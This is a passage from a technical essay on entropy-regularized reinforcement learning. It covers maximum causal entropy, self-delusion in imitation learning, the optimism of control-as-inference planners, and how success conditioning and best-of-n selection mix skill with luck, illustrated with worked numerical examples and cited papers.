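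Causal entropy and divergence from a uniform policy also differ if the agent decides when to stop, because each extra step can add entropy. A language model with 100,000 possible tokens could gain up to 16.6 bits of entropy for each extra token in its answer, but extra tokens don't lower its divergence from a uniform policy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by maximizing causal entropy per step in runs that never end.

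For a language-model agent, a uniform policy would write random tokens. A trained model is a far more useful reference.

### Does the principle ignore useful information?

Ziebart and colleagues choose the probabilities for each action without counting the results that might follow. A later version of the work, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, justifies this by arguing that later observations aren't available when the agent acts. Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, objects that not knowing a later observation is no reason to ignore what one does know about how it will arise.

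In Janzing's example, a ball enters a device by one of three entrances and leaves by one of three exits. Entrance 1 leads to exit 2 or exit 3, and the other two entrances both lead to exit 1. A switch can turn these channels off, and then any entrance can lead to any exit. There are four possible routes with the channels on and nine with them off, which makes 13 combinations. Entrance 1 appears in five of them and each of the others in four. Giving all 13 equal weight therefore makes the probability of entrance 1 5/13, or 38%, whereas the maximum causal entropy principle makes it 1/3.

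Janzing also prefers 1/3, but for a different reason. One mechanism determines where the ball enters, and a separate one determines where each entrance leads. With the channels on, there are 27 ways to assign an exit to each entrance, and the layout rules out 25 of them. This gives no information about where the ball enters, so the three entrances stay equally likely.

The argument holds only if a mechanism imposes the restriction. If a witness only reports that this ball took one of the four routes, it is reasonable to weight the routes equally, which gives entrance 1 probability 1/2. It is natural to assume separate mechanisms for an agent and its environment, but the assumption is less obvious after training has fitted the agent's policy to the environment.

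The best argument for maximising causal entropy is a guarantee about prediction, and it doesn't depend on counting combinations. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum causal entropy policy is the prediction with the lowest worst-case log loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the prediction gave to the agent's actions. The worst case covers every policy with the required average features. In outline, the proof uses the recursion, where the logarithm of each action's probability is Q − V. Over a run, the V terms cancel on average, except the one at the start. What remains depends only on the average features, so the prediction has the same loss against every policy in the set. Any other prediction has a higher loss against the maximum causal entropy policy, which is in the set, so its worst case is higher too.

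Assigning probability 1/3 to each entrance gives a log loss of 1.58 bits wherever the ball enters. The prediction based on 13 combinations gives a log loss of 1.70 bits if the ball always uses entrance 2.

This reply works because the loss counts only actions. Somebody who also had to predict the result of the web search would minimise their worst-case loss by giving a search probability 8/9. Their loss would then be 3.17 bits whatever the agent does, whereas giving each action probability 1/2 can lead to a loss of 4 bits. The right quantity is therefore causal entropy for predicting an agent's choices and whole-run entropy for predicting complete logs.

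### An agent that takes its own action as evidence

An expert's actions can be evidence about the world, because the expert may know things that the log doesn't contain. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows what happens when a model trained on an expert's actions treats its own actions as evidence too, although they contain no information it didn't already have.

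In their game, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. In these records the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. The model therefore learns to pick each box half the time, and to expect a prize after either choice.

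When the model plays the game itself, it picks a box at random. If it then treats the pick as one of the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, although the correct probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion.

The correct and mistaken calculations differ by one factor. Let θ be the location of the prize, and let do(a) mean that the model chose the action without knowing θ. Then

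mistaken: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

correct: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(a | θ) is the expert's probability of opening that box. The correct calculation leaves this factor out. In the notation of causal conditioning, an agent should learn about the world from the factors in E(o‖a) and not from those in π(a‖o).

The mistake can persist even when the results contradict it. Ortega and colleagues also simulate a gambler with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If a model treats its own choice as evidence of which machine is best, playing a machine multiplies by six the odds that it is the best one rather than any given other machine. Losing divides those odds by three. Each loss therefore doubles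 the odds in favour of the machine just played, when it should cut them to a third.

The deluded model settled on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds. When the model treated its actions as its own choices, it played the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds of every run. Three runs are only an illustration, but the odds explain the result.

The game with the boxes also shows how self-delusion relates to trajectory KL. The expert and the model open each box equally often, so the action terms sum to zero. But the expert always finds the prize, while the model finds it half the time. The divergence of the expert's runs from the model's is 1 bit, and the divergence of the model's runs from the expert's is infinite, because the expert never finds a frog. Both divergences come entirely from the environment term, which doesn't cancel even though both play with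 the same boxes, because the log omits what the expert knew.

Language models learn from text by people who knew more than they wrote down. If an engineer writes in a log that the bug is in the cache, the engineer has probably checked. A model trained on such logs may write the same sentence as a guess and then carry on as if somebody had checked. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, for example if the agent has read the same error messages as the engineer. It can be large when the observations are ambiguous.

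Their remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts says what they would have done at each step. The model's own action goes into the history, but the training loss depends on how well the model predicted the expert's action. Old logs aren't enough, because they no longer apply once the model does something the expert didn't. Training an agent on the results of its own runs should also help, since it makes its guesses in those runs without knowing the hidden facts.

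## When the environment's probabilities are allowed to shift

An agent deludes itself if it treats its own action as evidence about the world. A planner can make a similar mistake by treating success as evidence. If it assumes that a run will go well and infers which actions probably led to that result, it also assumes that the environment's random outcomes were probably favourable. The divergence between the planned runs and the base policy's runs then includes an environment term, even though the real environment hasn't changed.

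### Control as inference

Control as inference turns planning into a question about probabilities. It starts with the base policy's runs in the real environment, weights each run by the exponential of its total reward R, and rescales:

P\*(τ) = P₀(τ) × exp[R(τ)]/Z.

Here P₀ is the base policy's distribution over runs, and Z is the average of exp[R(τ)] over those runs. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives P\* from Bayes' rule. He gives each step an imaginary yes-or-no label, "optimal", which is yes with probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward. (Subtracting a constant from every reward keeps these probabilities at or below 1.) P\* is the posterior, the distribution over runs given that every step is labelled optimal. In each state, the policy picks each action as often as that action follows the state in P\*.

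The weighting works like a random filter in which each extra unit of reward multiplies a run's chance of being kept by e, or about 2.7. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) contrasts this graded weighting with keeping only the runs that succeeded. The idea is still in use, and *Follow the Winners* (2026), which presents a method for reinforcement fine-tuning, traces it back to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997.

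Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, and a gamble, which gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The base policy picks each action half the time.

| Run | Base probability | exp(reward) | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.36 |
| Gamble wins | 0.1 | 20.09 | 0.53 |
| Gamble loses | 0.4 | 1 | 0.11 |

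The posterior contains the gamble with probability 0.64. When it does, the gamble wins with probability 0.53/0.64, or 0.83.

### Planning as if luck could be chosen

In the real environment, the gamble still wins only 20% of the time, and its average reward of 0.6 is less than the safe action's. The average reward in the posterior is 1.96, but an agent that follows the posterior's policy gets only 0.74, less than the 0.80 it would get by following the base policy without planning.

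The posterior diverges from the base policy's runs by 0.914 bits, which the chain rule splits into 0.057 bits from the agent's choice and 0.857 bits from the environment. The plan went wrong because about 94% of the optimization went into the gamble's outcome, which the agent can't control.

The same error appears in the formula that values an action by the states it may lead to, which reinforcement learning researchers call a backup. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the average of exp(reward still to come) over the base policy's runs from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the same quantity after action a. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

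exp Q(s, a) = exp r(s, a) × avg[exp V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Taking logarithms gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln avg[exp V(s′)].

The soft Bellman recursion uses avg[V(s′)] instead. The logarithm of the average exponential is never lower than the ordinary average, and the two are equal only if every possible next state has the same value. For the gamble, the ordinary average is 0.6, while the optimistic backup gives ln(0.2e³ + 0.8), or 1.57. The posterior's environment kernel is

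E\*(s′ | s, a) = E(s′ | s, a) × exp V(s′)/avg[exp V(s′)],

which raises the probability of each next state that has an above-average exp V.

Levine warns that one very good outcome can dominate this backup even if other outcomes are likely and terrible. Suppose the payoff for losing the gamble drops from 0 to −1,000. The average payoff falls from 0.6 to about −799, but the optimistic value falls only from 1.57 to 1.39, so the agent still gambles 60% of the time.

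*Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2023) calls this the optimistic agent problem and illustrates it with a grid in which an agent walks past a cliff. In six squares, the wind pushes the agent left or down, each with probability 35%. An agent that plans with the posterior expects to fall much less often than it does.

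The problem disappears in a deterministic environment, such as a single reply written without tools, because there is no luck to shift.

### Holding the environment fixed

Levine's repair uses variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a more convenient family. The family here contains every distribution over runs that uses the real starting distribution and the real environment kernel. Only the policy can vary. For any member q,

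D(q‖P\*) = total of the action terms − average reward + ln Z,

with divergences in nats. There are no environment terms, because q and the base policy's runs share a kernel. Since ln Z is a constant, minimizing this divergence means maximizing the average reward minus the action terms. This is the familiar KL penalty with β = 1, and its solution uses the ordinary average of V(s′). In the example, the repaired agent gambles with probability

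exp(0.6)/[exp(0.6) + exp(1)] = 0.40,

and earns 0.84 on average. It still gambles that often because the penalty keeps it close to the base policy. With β = 0.1 it would gamble less than 2% of the time.

The order of the two distributions matters as much as fixing the kernel. By the chain rule, D(P\*‖q) is the sum of an action term, which compares the posterior's policy with the new one, and an environment term that does not depend on the new policy. Copying the posterior's policy, which gambles 64% of the time, therefore minimizes the divergence. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025) state the general result in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*. Ordinary imitation learning minimizes a divergence in this order, so an engineer who trains a model to imitate reward-weighted runs will get the optimistic policy even if nobody alters the environment.

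The choice of distribution family also matters. A common shortcut, the mean-field approximation, breaks a distribution into independent parts. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) notes that if the kernel isn't held fixed, this approximation again tilts the environment's probabilities towards high-value next states.

Arriojas and colleagues instead keep exact inference but change the problem. They lower the prior probabilities of good outcomes by just enough that the posterior restores the true ones. In the example, the planner would set the gamble's chance of winning to 1.2%, which weighting by exp(reward) raises to the correct 20%. The gamble's optimistic value would then be 0.21, so the planner adds 0.39 to its reward to bring the value back to the true average of 0.6. In a windy maze with randomly placed traps, the method's answer matched that of standard planning algorithms.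 However, the method has to find the right adjustments, and these depend on the values it is meant to calculate.

### Separate weights for the agent and the environment

Exact inference lets the environment shift at a price, and Levine's repair forbids any shift. Bhole and colleagues treat these as two settings of one problem, in which the planner chooses both a policy π and an imagined environment kernel F. They work with costs. In terms of rewards, the planner optimizes

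avg[R(τ)] − β × Σₜ avg[D(π‖π₀)] − κ × Σₜ avg[D(F‖E)],

where the averages are over runs of π in the imagined environment. The policy weight β is positive, and the planner always chooses π to make the total as large as possible. The environment weight κ can have either sign. If κ is positive, the planner also chooses F to make the total as large as possible, so it imagines good luck. If κ is negative, it chooses F to make the total as small as possible, so it imagines bad luck. In both cases, a larger κ (ignoring its sign) keeps F closer to the real kernel E.

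The solution satisfies two recursions, starting from the last step:

V(s) = β ln Σₐ π₀(a | s) exp[Q(s, a)/β]

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + κ ln avg[exp(V(s′)/κ)],

where the average is over next states drawn from the real kernel. The policy weight appears only in the equation for V, and the environment weight only in the equation for Q. Particular weights give several standard kinds of control:

| Policy weight β | Environment weight κ | Kind of control |
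|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Infinite | Ordinary: maximizes average reward |
| Positive | Infinite | KL-penalized, including Levine's repair |
| Near zero | Positive | Risk-seeking |
| Near zero | Negative | Risk-averse |
| Positive | Equal to β | Exact posterior, linearly solvable |

An infinite κ has the same effect as fixing F to the real kernel. With β = 1, changing only κ has these effects on the example:

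| κ | Value of the gamble | Imagined chance of winning | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Infinite | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.21 | 0.012 | 0.31 |

If the policy penalty is negligible, the agent always takes the action with the higher value, so it switches from the safe action to the gamble when κ is positive and below about 2.2.

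Ordinary and risk-averse agents both prefer the safe action here, but in other cases they choose differently. Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025) give an example with three actions in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*. One pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, one pays 4 or nothing with equal probability, and one always pays 1. A risk-seeking agent takes the chance of 10, an ordinary agent takes the chance of 4, and a risk-averse agent takes the certain 1. Their method learns a model of the real environment and a second, shifted model, and trains the agent in the shifted one. They also cite earlier evidence that holding the environment fixed can produce overly random policies, so Levine's repair has problems too.

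Setting κ equal to β makes the mathematics much easier. If z(s) = exp[V(s)/β], the two recursions combine into

z(s) = Σₐ π₀(a | s) exp[r(s, a)/β] × avg[z(s′)].

This equation is linear in z, so a computer can solve it without searching for the best action at each state. Linearity also means that z is the average of exp(reward still to come/β) over the base policy's runs, which a researcher can estimate by running the base policy many times. A researcher can also mix solutions to simpler tasks to solve a combined one. These conveniences are part of the method's appeal, but the method is optimistic when the environment is random. The estimate can also be noisy, because it depends heavily on rare lucky runs. In the gambling example, one base run in ten supplies more than half of the average.

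The choice of κ matters more when the calculation is repeated. Bhole and colleagues show that if each round uses the last round's policy as its new base, the policy penalty gradually loses its effect. Each round never worsens the average reward if the environment is fixed, or the risk-seeking objective if the weights are equal. After ten rounds of the example with β = 1, the agent with a fixed environment gambles in 1.8% of runs and the optimistic agent in 99.7%.

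### When optimism is justified

An optimistic environment term is legitimate if the controller can set the environment's probabilities and the penalty reflects the effort this takes. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, defines a class of problems that meet both conditions by construction. The controller directly chooses the probabilities of the next state, rather than choosing from a list of actions. The penalty is the KL divergence of those probabilities from the passive dynamics, which are the probabilities if the controller does nothing.

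In his simplest example, a coin is fair if left alone, and the cost is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The controller can bias the coin. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27, the same as weighting the fair coin by exp(−cost). The total cost is then 0.38, including 0.11 for the bias, compared with 0.5 for leaving the coin alone and 0.69 for forcing tails. The biased coin really does land on heads 27% of the time, so the shifted probabilities aren't a delusion here.

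The controller can't make a transition that is impossible under the passive dynamics. In Todorov's continuous version, the controller pushes an object that random forces also push. It can shift the average result of those forces but can't make them less variable. The KL penalty in this version equals an energy penalty proportional to the square of the push.

A deterministic maze also fits, because choosing a direction is the same as choosing the next square. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* starts from this case and needs an extension to handle random transitions. Todorov used his linear equation to find shortest paths on a map of 190,914 internet routers about five times faster than a standard method. In such problems, the divergence between transitions is a divergence between choices, so it belongs with the action terms.

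The linear method can still be a useful approximation when the controller has less freedom. Todorov tested it on a problem in which a machine deteriorates at random and the only decision is how much to spend on repairs. He built a linearly solvable problem that gave each level of spending its correct cost, solved it, and replaced the solution at each step with the nearest available level of spending. The resulting policy performed 0.9% worse than the best one, while a random policy performed 64% worse. But he had no bound on the error, so the result might not carry over to other problems.

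Optimism can also help an agent that doesn't know how its environment works. Suppose a new tool either always works, with probability 0.2, or never works. A working tool earns 3 per use, a broken one earns nothing, and the old tool always earns 1. Over 100 uses, an agent that sticks with the old tool earns 100. An agent that tries the new tool once and then uses whichever tool is better earns about 139 on average. With the original gamble, the agent would learn nothing about the next attempt from trying once.

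Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, in *Tractable Optimism*, a follow-up to their 2025 work, therefore apply the risk-seeking formula to uncertainty about the environment's rules. To a good approximation, the planner then maximizes

average reward + variance/(2κ),

where the variance measures how much a policy's expected reward depends on which rules turn out to be true. The extra term encourages the agent to try things whose value it doesn't yet know. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) similarly gets exploration from a posterior that assumes future success, with no separate bonus. A planner that could work out every consequence of learning would reach the 139 with ordinary averages, so optimism here is a cheap substitute for a much longer calculation. Bhole and colleagues leave open whether the usual guarantees for optimistic exploration survive their approximation. They also warn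 that the parts of an environment an agent knows least about may be unsafe.

### Intervention and filtering

The difference between changing the world and selecting lucky versions of it also comes up in proposals for safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. In an online discussion of the proposal, a critic worried that a sufficiently cautious system would either do nothing or lock the world into whichever path seemed least harmful.

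Dalrymple thought that doing nothing was the likelier failure, but that some valuable tasks, such as having robots install solar panels, could avoid it. Locking in a path, he argued, makes the future far more predictable than it needs to be to keep catastrophes below, say, one per millennium. He suggested an objective that would penalize this:

D(outcomes if the system intervenes‖outcomes after filtering for the goal).

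The outcomes on the left come from running the system in the model and recording what happens. Those on the right come from taking what might have happened anyway and keeping only the cases in which the goal was met.

Suppose the goal is to put solar panels on every roof in a town. Among the filtered cases, half the towns buy all their panels from one supplier. A system that installs the panels without changing that share adds nothing to the divergence, but one that also forces every town to use one supplier adds 1 bit. Fixing 20 independent facts of this kind would add 20 bits.

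This objective resembles Levine's repair. The system's own outcomes are the first argument of the divergence and keep their unfiltered probabilities, so the system gets no credit for luck it can't produce. If the outcomes are whole runs and the filter keeps each one in proportion to exp(reward), the two objectives are the same. A strict filter, which keeps only runs that meet a goal, penalises failure much more heavily. Suppose the goal in the gambling example is to earn at least 1. Five sixths of the filtered runs then use the safe action and one sixth are winning gambles. Always playing safe gives a divergence of 0.26 bits, but any policy that ever gambles has an infinite divergence, because it sometimes loses and no filtered run does. In an environment where every policy can fail, they all have an infinite divergence, so the objective can't rank them.

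The critic called the penalty on extra facts a "two-edged sword", because it also discourages the many things people want that no specification mentions. If half the filtered towns have a working emergency power supply, guaranteeing one for every town adds 1 bit to the divergence, as much as forcing them all to use one supplier. The objection is serious because the divergence depends only on how common a fact is, not on whether anyone wants it. The critic also suspected that most ways of keeping catastrophes below one per millennium would still be highly undesirable. As a fail-safe, Dalrymple proposed that the system's goals cover only a limited period, but the critic asked whether that would also remove any guarantee about what happens afterwards.

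Another participant asked what a guarantee is worth if the real world differs from the model. The reply was that some guarantees can hold even when the model is imperfect, and that a monitor could watch for signs of error and switch the system to a safe mode. The question also matters for Levine's repair, which holds the environment fixed at whatever the planner believes it to be. If the model wrongly put the gamble's chance of winning at 0.83, the repaired agent would gamble 82% of the time, more often than the optimistic agent would with a correct model.

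## Selecting successful runs: choice and luck

Developers who run an agent many times and keep the runs that passed are selecting partly for good luck. This luck actually occurred, unlike the luck a planner relies on when it assumes it will succeed. The kept runs diverge from the base policy's ordinary runs in the environment terms as well as the action terms, although nobody has changed the model or the environment.

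### What a filter adds to each term

Suppose the base policy tries to fix a bug with either a careful edit or a quick one, each with probability 1/2. The tests pass after 80% of careful edits and 40% of quick ones. An engineer keeps only the runs that pass.

| Run | Base probability | Probability among kept runs |
|---|---|---|
| Careful edit, tests pass | 0.4 | 0.667 |
| Careful edit, tests fail | 0.1 | 0 |
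| Quick edit, tests pass | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| Quick edit, tests fail | 0.3 | 0 |

The base policy passes in 60% of runs, so by the halving rule the kept runs diverge from the base policy's runs by log₂(1/0.6), or 0.737 bits.

The chain rule splits this total. Careful edits make up half of the base policy's runs and two thirds of the kept ones, so the action term is

2/3 × log₂(4/3) + 1/3 × log₂(2/3) = 0.082 bits.

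The tests always pass in the kept runs, so the environment term is

2/3 × log₂(1/0.8) + 1/3 × log₂(1/0.4) = 0.655 bits.

About 89% of the divergence comes from how the tests turned out, and only 11% from how the agent edited the code.

Longer runs split in the same way. Let V(h) now be the base policy's probability of success from history h, and Q(h, a) the same probability after action a. By Bayes' rule, the kept runs look as if they came from the policy and kernel

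π₊(a | h) = π₀(a | h) × Q(h, a)/V(h)

E₊(o | h, a) = E(o | h, a) × V(h′)/Q(h, a),

where h′ is the history once o has arrived. The filter makes an action more common if it raised the chance of success, and it does the same for an observation. Multiplied over a whole run, the Vs and Qs cancel until only the overall success rate is left.

### Delivering a run and training on it

If the engineer delivers the patch from a kept run, the luck is real, because that patch exists and it passed. If the engineer instead trains a model to imitate the kept runs, the model learns to edit carefully two thirds of the time. It then passes in

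2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 67%

of new runs, although every run in its training data passed.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split a run's result in a way that explains the other 33 points. They treat the environment as a second agent, called nature, and write the result as the base policy's average plus a part due to the agent's actions (skill) and a part due to nature's (luck). When a careful edit passes, its result is 1 = 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2. When a quick edit passes, its result is 1 = 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.6, with less skill and more luck. The kept runs beat the base average by 0.4, of which 0.067 is skill, which imitation keeps, and 0.333 is luck, which it doesn't.

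The next table changes how much the choice of edit matters, while the base policy still passes 60% of the time.

| Pass rate, careful / quick | Action term | Environment term | Imitating policy's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0 bits | 0.737 bits | 60% |
| 80% / 40% | 0.082 bits | 0.655 bits | 67% |
| 100% / 20% | 0.350 bits | 0.387 bits | 87% |

The engineer sees the same thing in all three cases: 60% of runs survive the filter, and all of the survivors pass.

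If luck helped produce the patch, for example because a search happened to return the right file, the benefit lasts after the run is delivered. But if the luck was in a flaky test suite, the delivered patch passes a rerun only 67% of the time, which is no better than the imitating policy.

Selection can also make an improvement look bigger than it is. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) presents a method for revising the written skills that an agent consults. The method allows up to five revisions for each failed task and counts the task as solved if any attempt passes, so some tasks could pass by luck alone. To test for this, the researchers ran the unrevised skills five more times on all 87 tasks. Depending on the model, revision solved 9 to 11 more tasks than these repeats, and 8 or 9 more than the repeats and the original attempt combined. Luck therefore explains only part of the gain. The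 same control would probably be worth running for any best-of-several score.

### What imitating success optimizes

Success conditioning goes by several names. In language-model training it is often called rejection sampling, and it is now a standard part of many training pipelines. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Daniel Russo works out which optimization problem the method solves.

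Russo first separates two occupancy measures that are easy to confuse, one over the states in the base policy's successful runs and the other over the states the imitating policy reaches in its own runs. Suppose an agent calls a web service that is down half the time, and its runs succeed 90% of the time when the service is up and 30% when it is down. The service is down in only 25% of the successful runs, but it is down in 50% of the imitating policy's runs.

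This matters when training is imperfect, because the model gets little practice in states that are rare in the data because of luck. Let M be the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the imitating policy visits a state to how often successful runs visit it. Here M is 0.5/0.25, or 2. If a trained model's imitation loss is Δ nats per run above the minimum, its success rate differs from the exact imitating policy's by at most √(MΔ/2). (Russo's statement of the theorem inverts the ratio, but his proof uses the one given here.) With Δ = 0.01, the limit is 10 percentage points for M = 2 and about 7 for M = 1.

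Russo says that M is 1 whenever transitions are deterministic, as when a language model writes a reply without tools. This is right for a single prompt but can fail across a mixture of tasks, because the filter also selects easy tasks. If half the bugs are easy and get fixed 90% of the time, and half are hard and get fixed 10% of the time, then 90% of the kept runs come from easy bugs and M is 5.

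His main theorem says that exact success conditioning solves a trust-region problem, which means finding the largest improvement within a limited change of policy. The problem is to maximize

Σₛ m₀(s) Σₐ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

subject to

Σₛ m₊(s) χ²(π‖π₀ in state s) ≤ Σₛ m₊(s) I(s).

Here m₀(s) is the expected number of visits to state s in the base policy's runs, and m₊(s) is the expected number in its successful runs. The difference Q − V is the advantage of an action, or how much it raises the chance of success above the base policy's average. The objective only approximates the improvement, because it ignores how a new policy changes which states the agent visits. The action-influence I(s) is the variance of Q over the base policy's actions, divided by V². It is large when the base policy's random choice of action makes a big difference to the chance of success.

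The limit on the change therefore comes from the data, whereas in most trust-region methods a developer sets it. In the coding example, a policy that edits carefully with probability p has a chi-squared divergence of 4(p − 1/2)² from the base policy, and the limit on this divergence is 1/9. The largest allowed p is 2/3, which is exactly the share of careful edits in the kept runs.

Russo also proves that three quantities are equal in every state. In the example they are:

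- **Relative advantage:** the pass rate rises from 0.6 to 0.667, and 0.067/0.6 = 0.111.
- **Policy change:** the chi-squared divergence is (2/3)²/0.5 + (1/3)²/0.5 − 1 = 0.111.
- **Action-influence:** the two pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a mean of 0.6, and (0.2/0.6)² = 0.111.

None of these can be negative, so exact success conditioning never makes success less likely. When it fails, it does so by barely changing the policy. Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a one-step choice between two options with random payoffs. One option succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the base policy picks each half the time. After success conditioning, it picks the better option 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005% and closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. The filter discards half the runs, so the kept runs diverge from the originals by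 one bit, of which the action term accounts for only about 0.00007 bits.

Developers could use this equality to check training without running the new policy. They would compute the chi-squared divergence between the old and new policies on the successful runs they already have. If it is tiny, they should expect a tiny improvement. They need each policy's full distribution over actions, because the recorded actions come from successful runs and would bias the estimate. The check also assumes that training has reproduced the success-conditioned policy accurately, and Russo leaves open how well it works in large-scale training.

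### Repeating the filter

Russo asked what happens if developers repeat the procedure, filtering the new policy's runs and training again. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the policy converges to the best one that uses only actions the base policy sometimes takes. In the coding example, each round doubles the odds of a careful edit. The pass rate rises from 60% to 67%, 72% and 76%, reaches 79% after five rounds, and approaches a limit of 80%, because even a careful edit fails one time in five. In the near-equal bandit, picking the better option 99% of the time would take about 230 rounds, even with unlimited data in each.

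Each round needs new runs. Russo also shows that if developers collect them after every small training step, success conditioning changes the policy in the same direction as REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

### How much of the variation is luck

For runs with one decision, Russo's identity implies that the fraction of the kept runs' gain that remains after imitation equals the share of the variance in success that comes from the agent's choice. In the coding example, that share is 0.04/0.24, or one sixth, which matches the 0.067 due to skill out of a total gain of 0.4.

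In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) measured something close to this for a small language-model agent that handles orders and support tickets in a simulated office. Tool calls failed at random, for example by returning temporary errors or out-of-date results. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib drew eight schedules of faults and ran the agent eight times under each. The luck share, which is the fraction of the variance in reward that the schedule explains, rose from 33–38% before training to 44–53% after.

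The rest is partly luck too, because it includes cases where a fault hurts only if the agent reacts badly. So choice alone could explain at most about half of the variance after training. As a rough guide, a model trained on this agent's successful runs might keep half of their gain or less. The fault rates were chosen to make luck matter, so these numbers don't apply to other agents.

Sakib gave all the runs in a comparison the same schedule of faults, so that a run couldn't look better just because its tools worked. The final success rate under faults averaged 66.8%, compared with 61.8% for separate schedules, and was higher in all three pairs of training runs. But the method missed Sakib's preregistered target for faster learning. Sharing a schedule can also hurt training, because one bad schedule can make every run in a group fail and leave nothing to compare.

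### Agents trained to expect a high return

Researchers encountered the same problem earlier in return-conditioned agents. The best known is the Decision Transformer of 2021, which learns to predict the next action from the history and the return, which is the total reward the run went on to earn. The user then specifies a high return, and the model takes the actions that usually preceded one.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how this fails with a gambling game. A random policy picks among three actions equally often. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the other never pays exactly 1. Of the runs that earned 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the first gamble. An agent asked for a return of 1 copies those proportions and averages

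2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

More data doesn't help, because the proportions are already correct.

Paster and colleagues also proved when such an agent can reliably get what it is asked for. The condition is that, given the history, knowing that the run reached the goal does not help predict what the environment did next, so selecting for the goal adds no environment term. An earlier version of the theorem used only the latest state instead of the full history, and they corrected it after other researchers found a counterexample.

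Their fix, ESPER, sorts runs into groups that reflect the agent's behaviour and not its luck. One network assigns the groups, a second predicts the environment's next state from them, and training penalizes any grouping that improves the second network's predictions. ESPER then labels each run with the average return of its group and trains the agent on those labels. In the gambling game, a good grouping puts each action in its own group, so a lucky gamble gets the label −2.5.

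They tested it on the gambling game, on Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes fails to block the rightmost column, and on a short version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048. In all three, the best possible average is 1.

| Task | Return-conditioned | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

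Conservative Q-Learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action. With a simpler network, the return-conditioned agent's score in Connect Four fell to 0.24, while ESPER's stayed at 0.99. The researchers built these tasks to expose the flaw. ESPER also needs a decent model of the environment and careful tuning. On deterministic control tasks, where there is no luck to remove, ESPER did about as well as the Decision Transformer.

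These failures seem to contradict Russo's proof that success conditioning never does harm. He explains them as a mismatch between what the filter counts as success and what the developer wants. In the gambling game, the filter counts a run as a success if it earns exactly 1. The agent's success rate rose from 50% to 83%, but that measure leaves out how much the other runs lost.

A mismatch can make the agent worse than its base policy. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe reward of 1 and a gamble that gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.2. Keeping only runs with a reward of at least 2 leaves only winning gambles. A policy that imitates these runs always gambles and averages 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the base policy. Russo instead labels each run a success at random, with a probability proportional to its reward. A safe run then counts as a success one third of the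 time, and a winning gamble always does. The policy that imitates these successes plays safe 62.5% of the time and averages 0.85.

High thresholds can help. Russo simulated 100 options, of which 99 had an average reward of 0.5 and one had a reliable reward of about 0.9. A fairly high threshold picked out the good option much faster than random labels did, but a very high one favoured the most erratic of the other 99, and average reward fell.

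### Best-of-n over whole runs

Best-of-n applies selection when the agent is used. It draws n complete runs and delivers the one with the highest score. The usual formula for its divergence from the base policy is

ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

For n = 8 this is 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits, and for n = 1,000 it is 8.5 bits.

To see where it comes from, replace each run's score with its rank u, the fraction of the base policy's runs that score lower. If ties are negligible, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, and its divergence from a uniform distribution is

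ln n + (n − 1) × avg[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Among runs with the same rank, best-of-n has no preference, so nothing else contributes.

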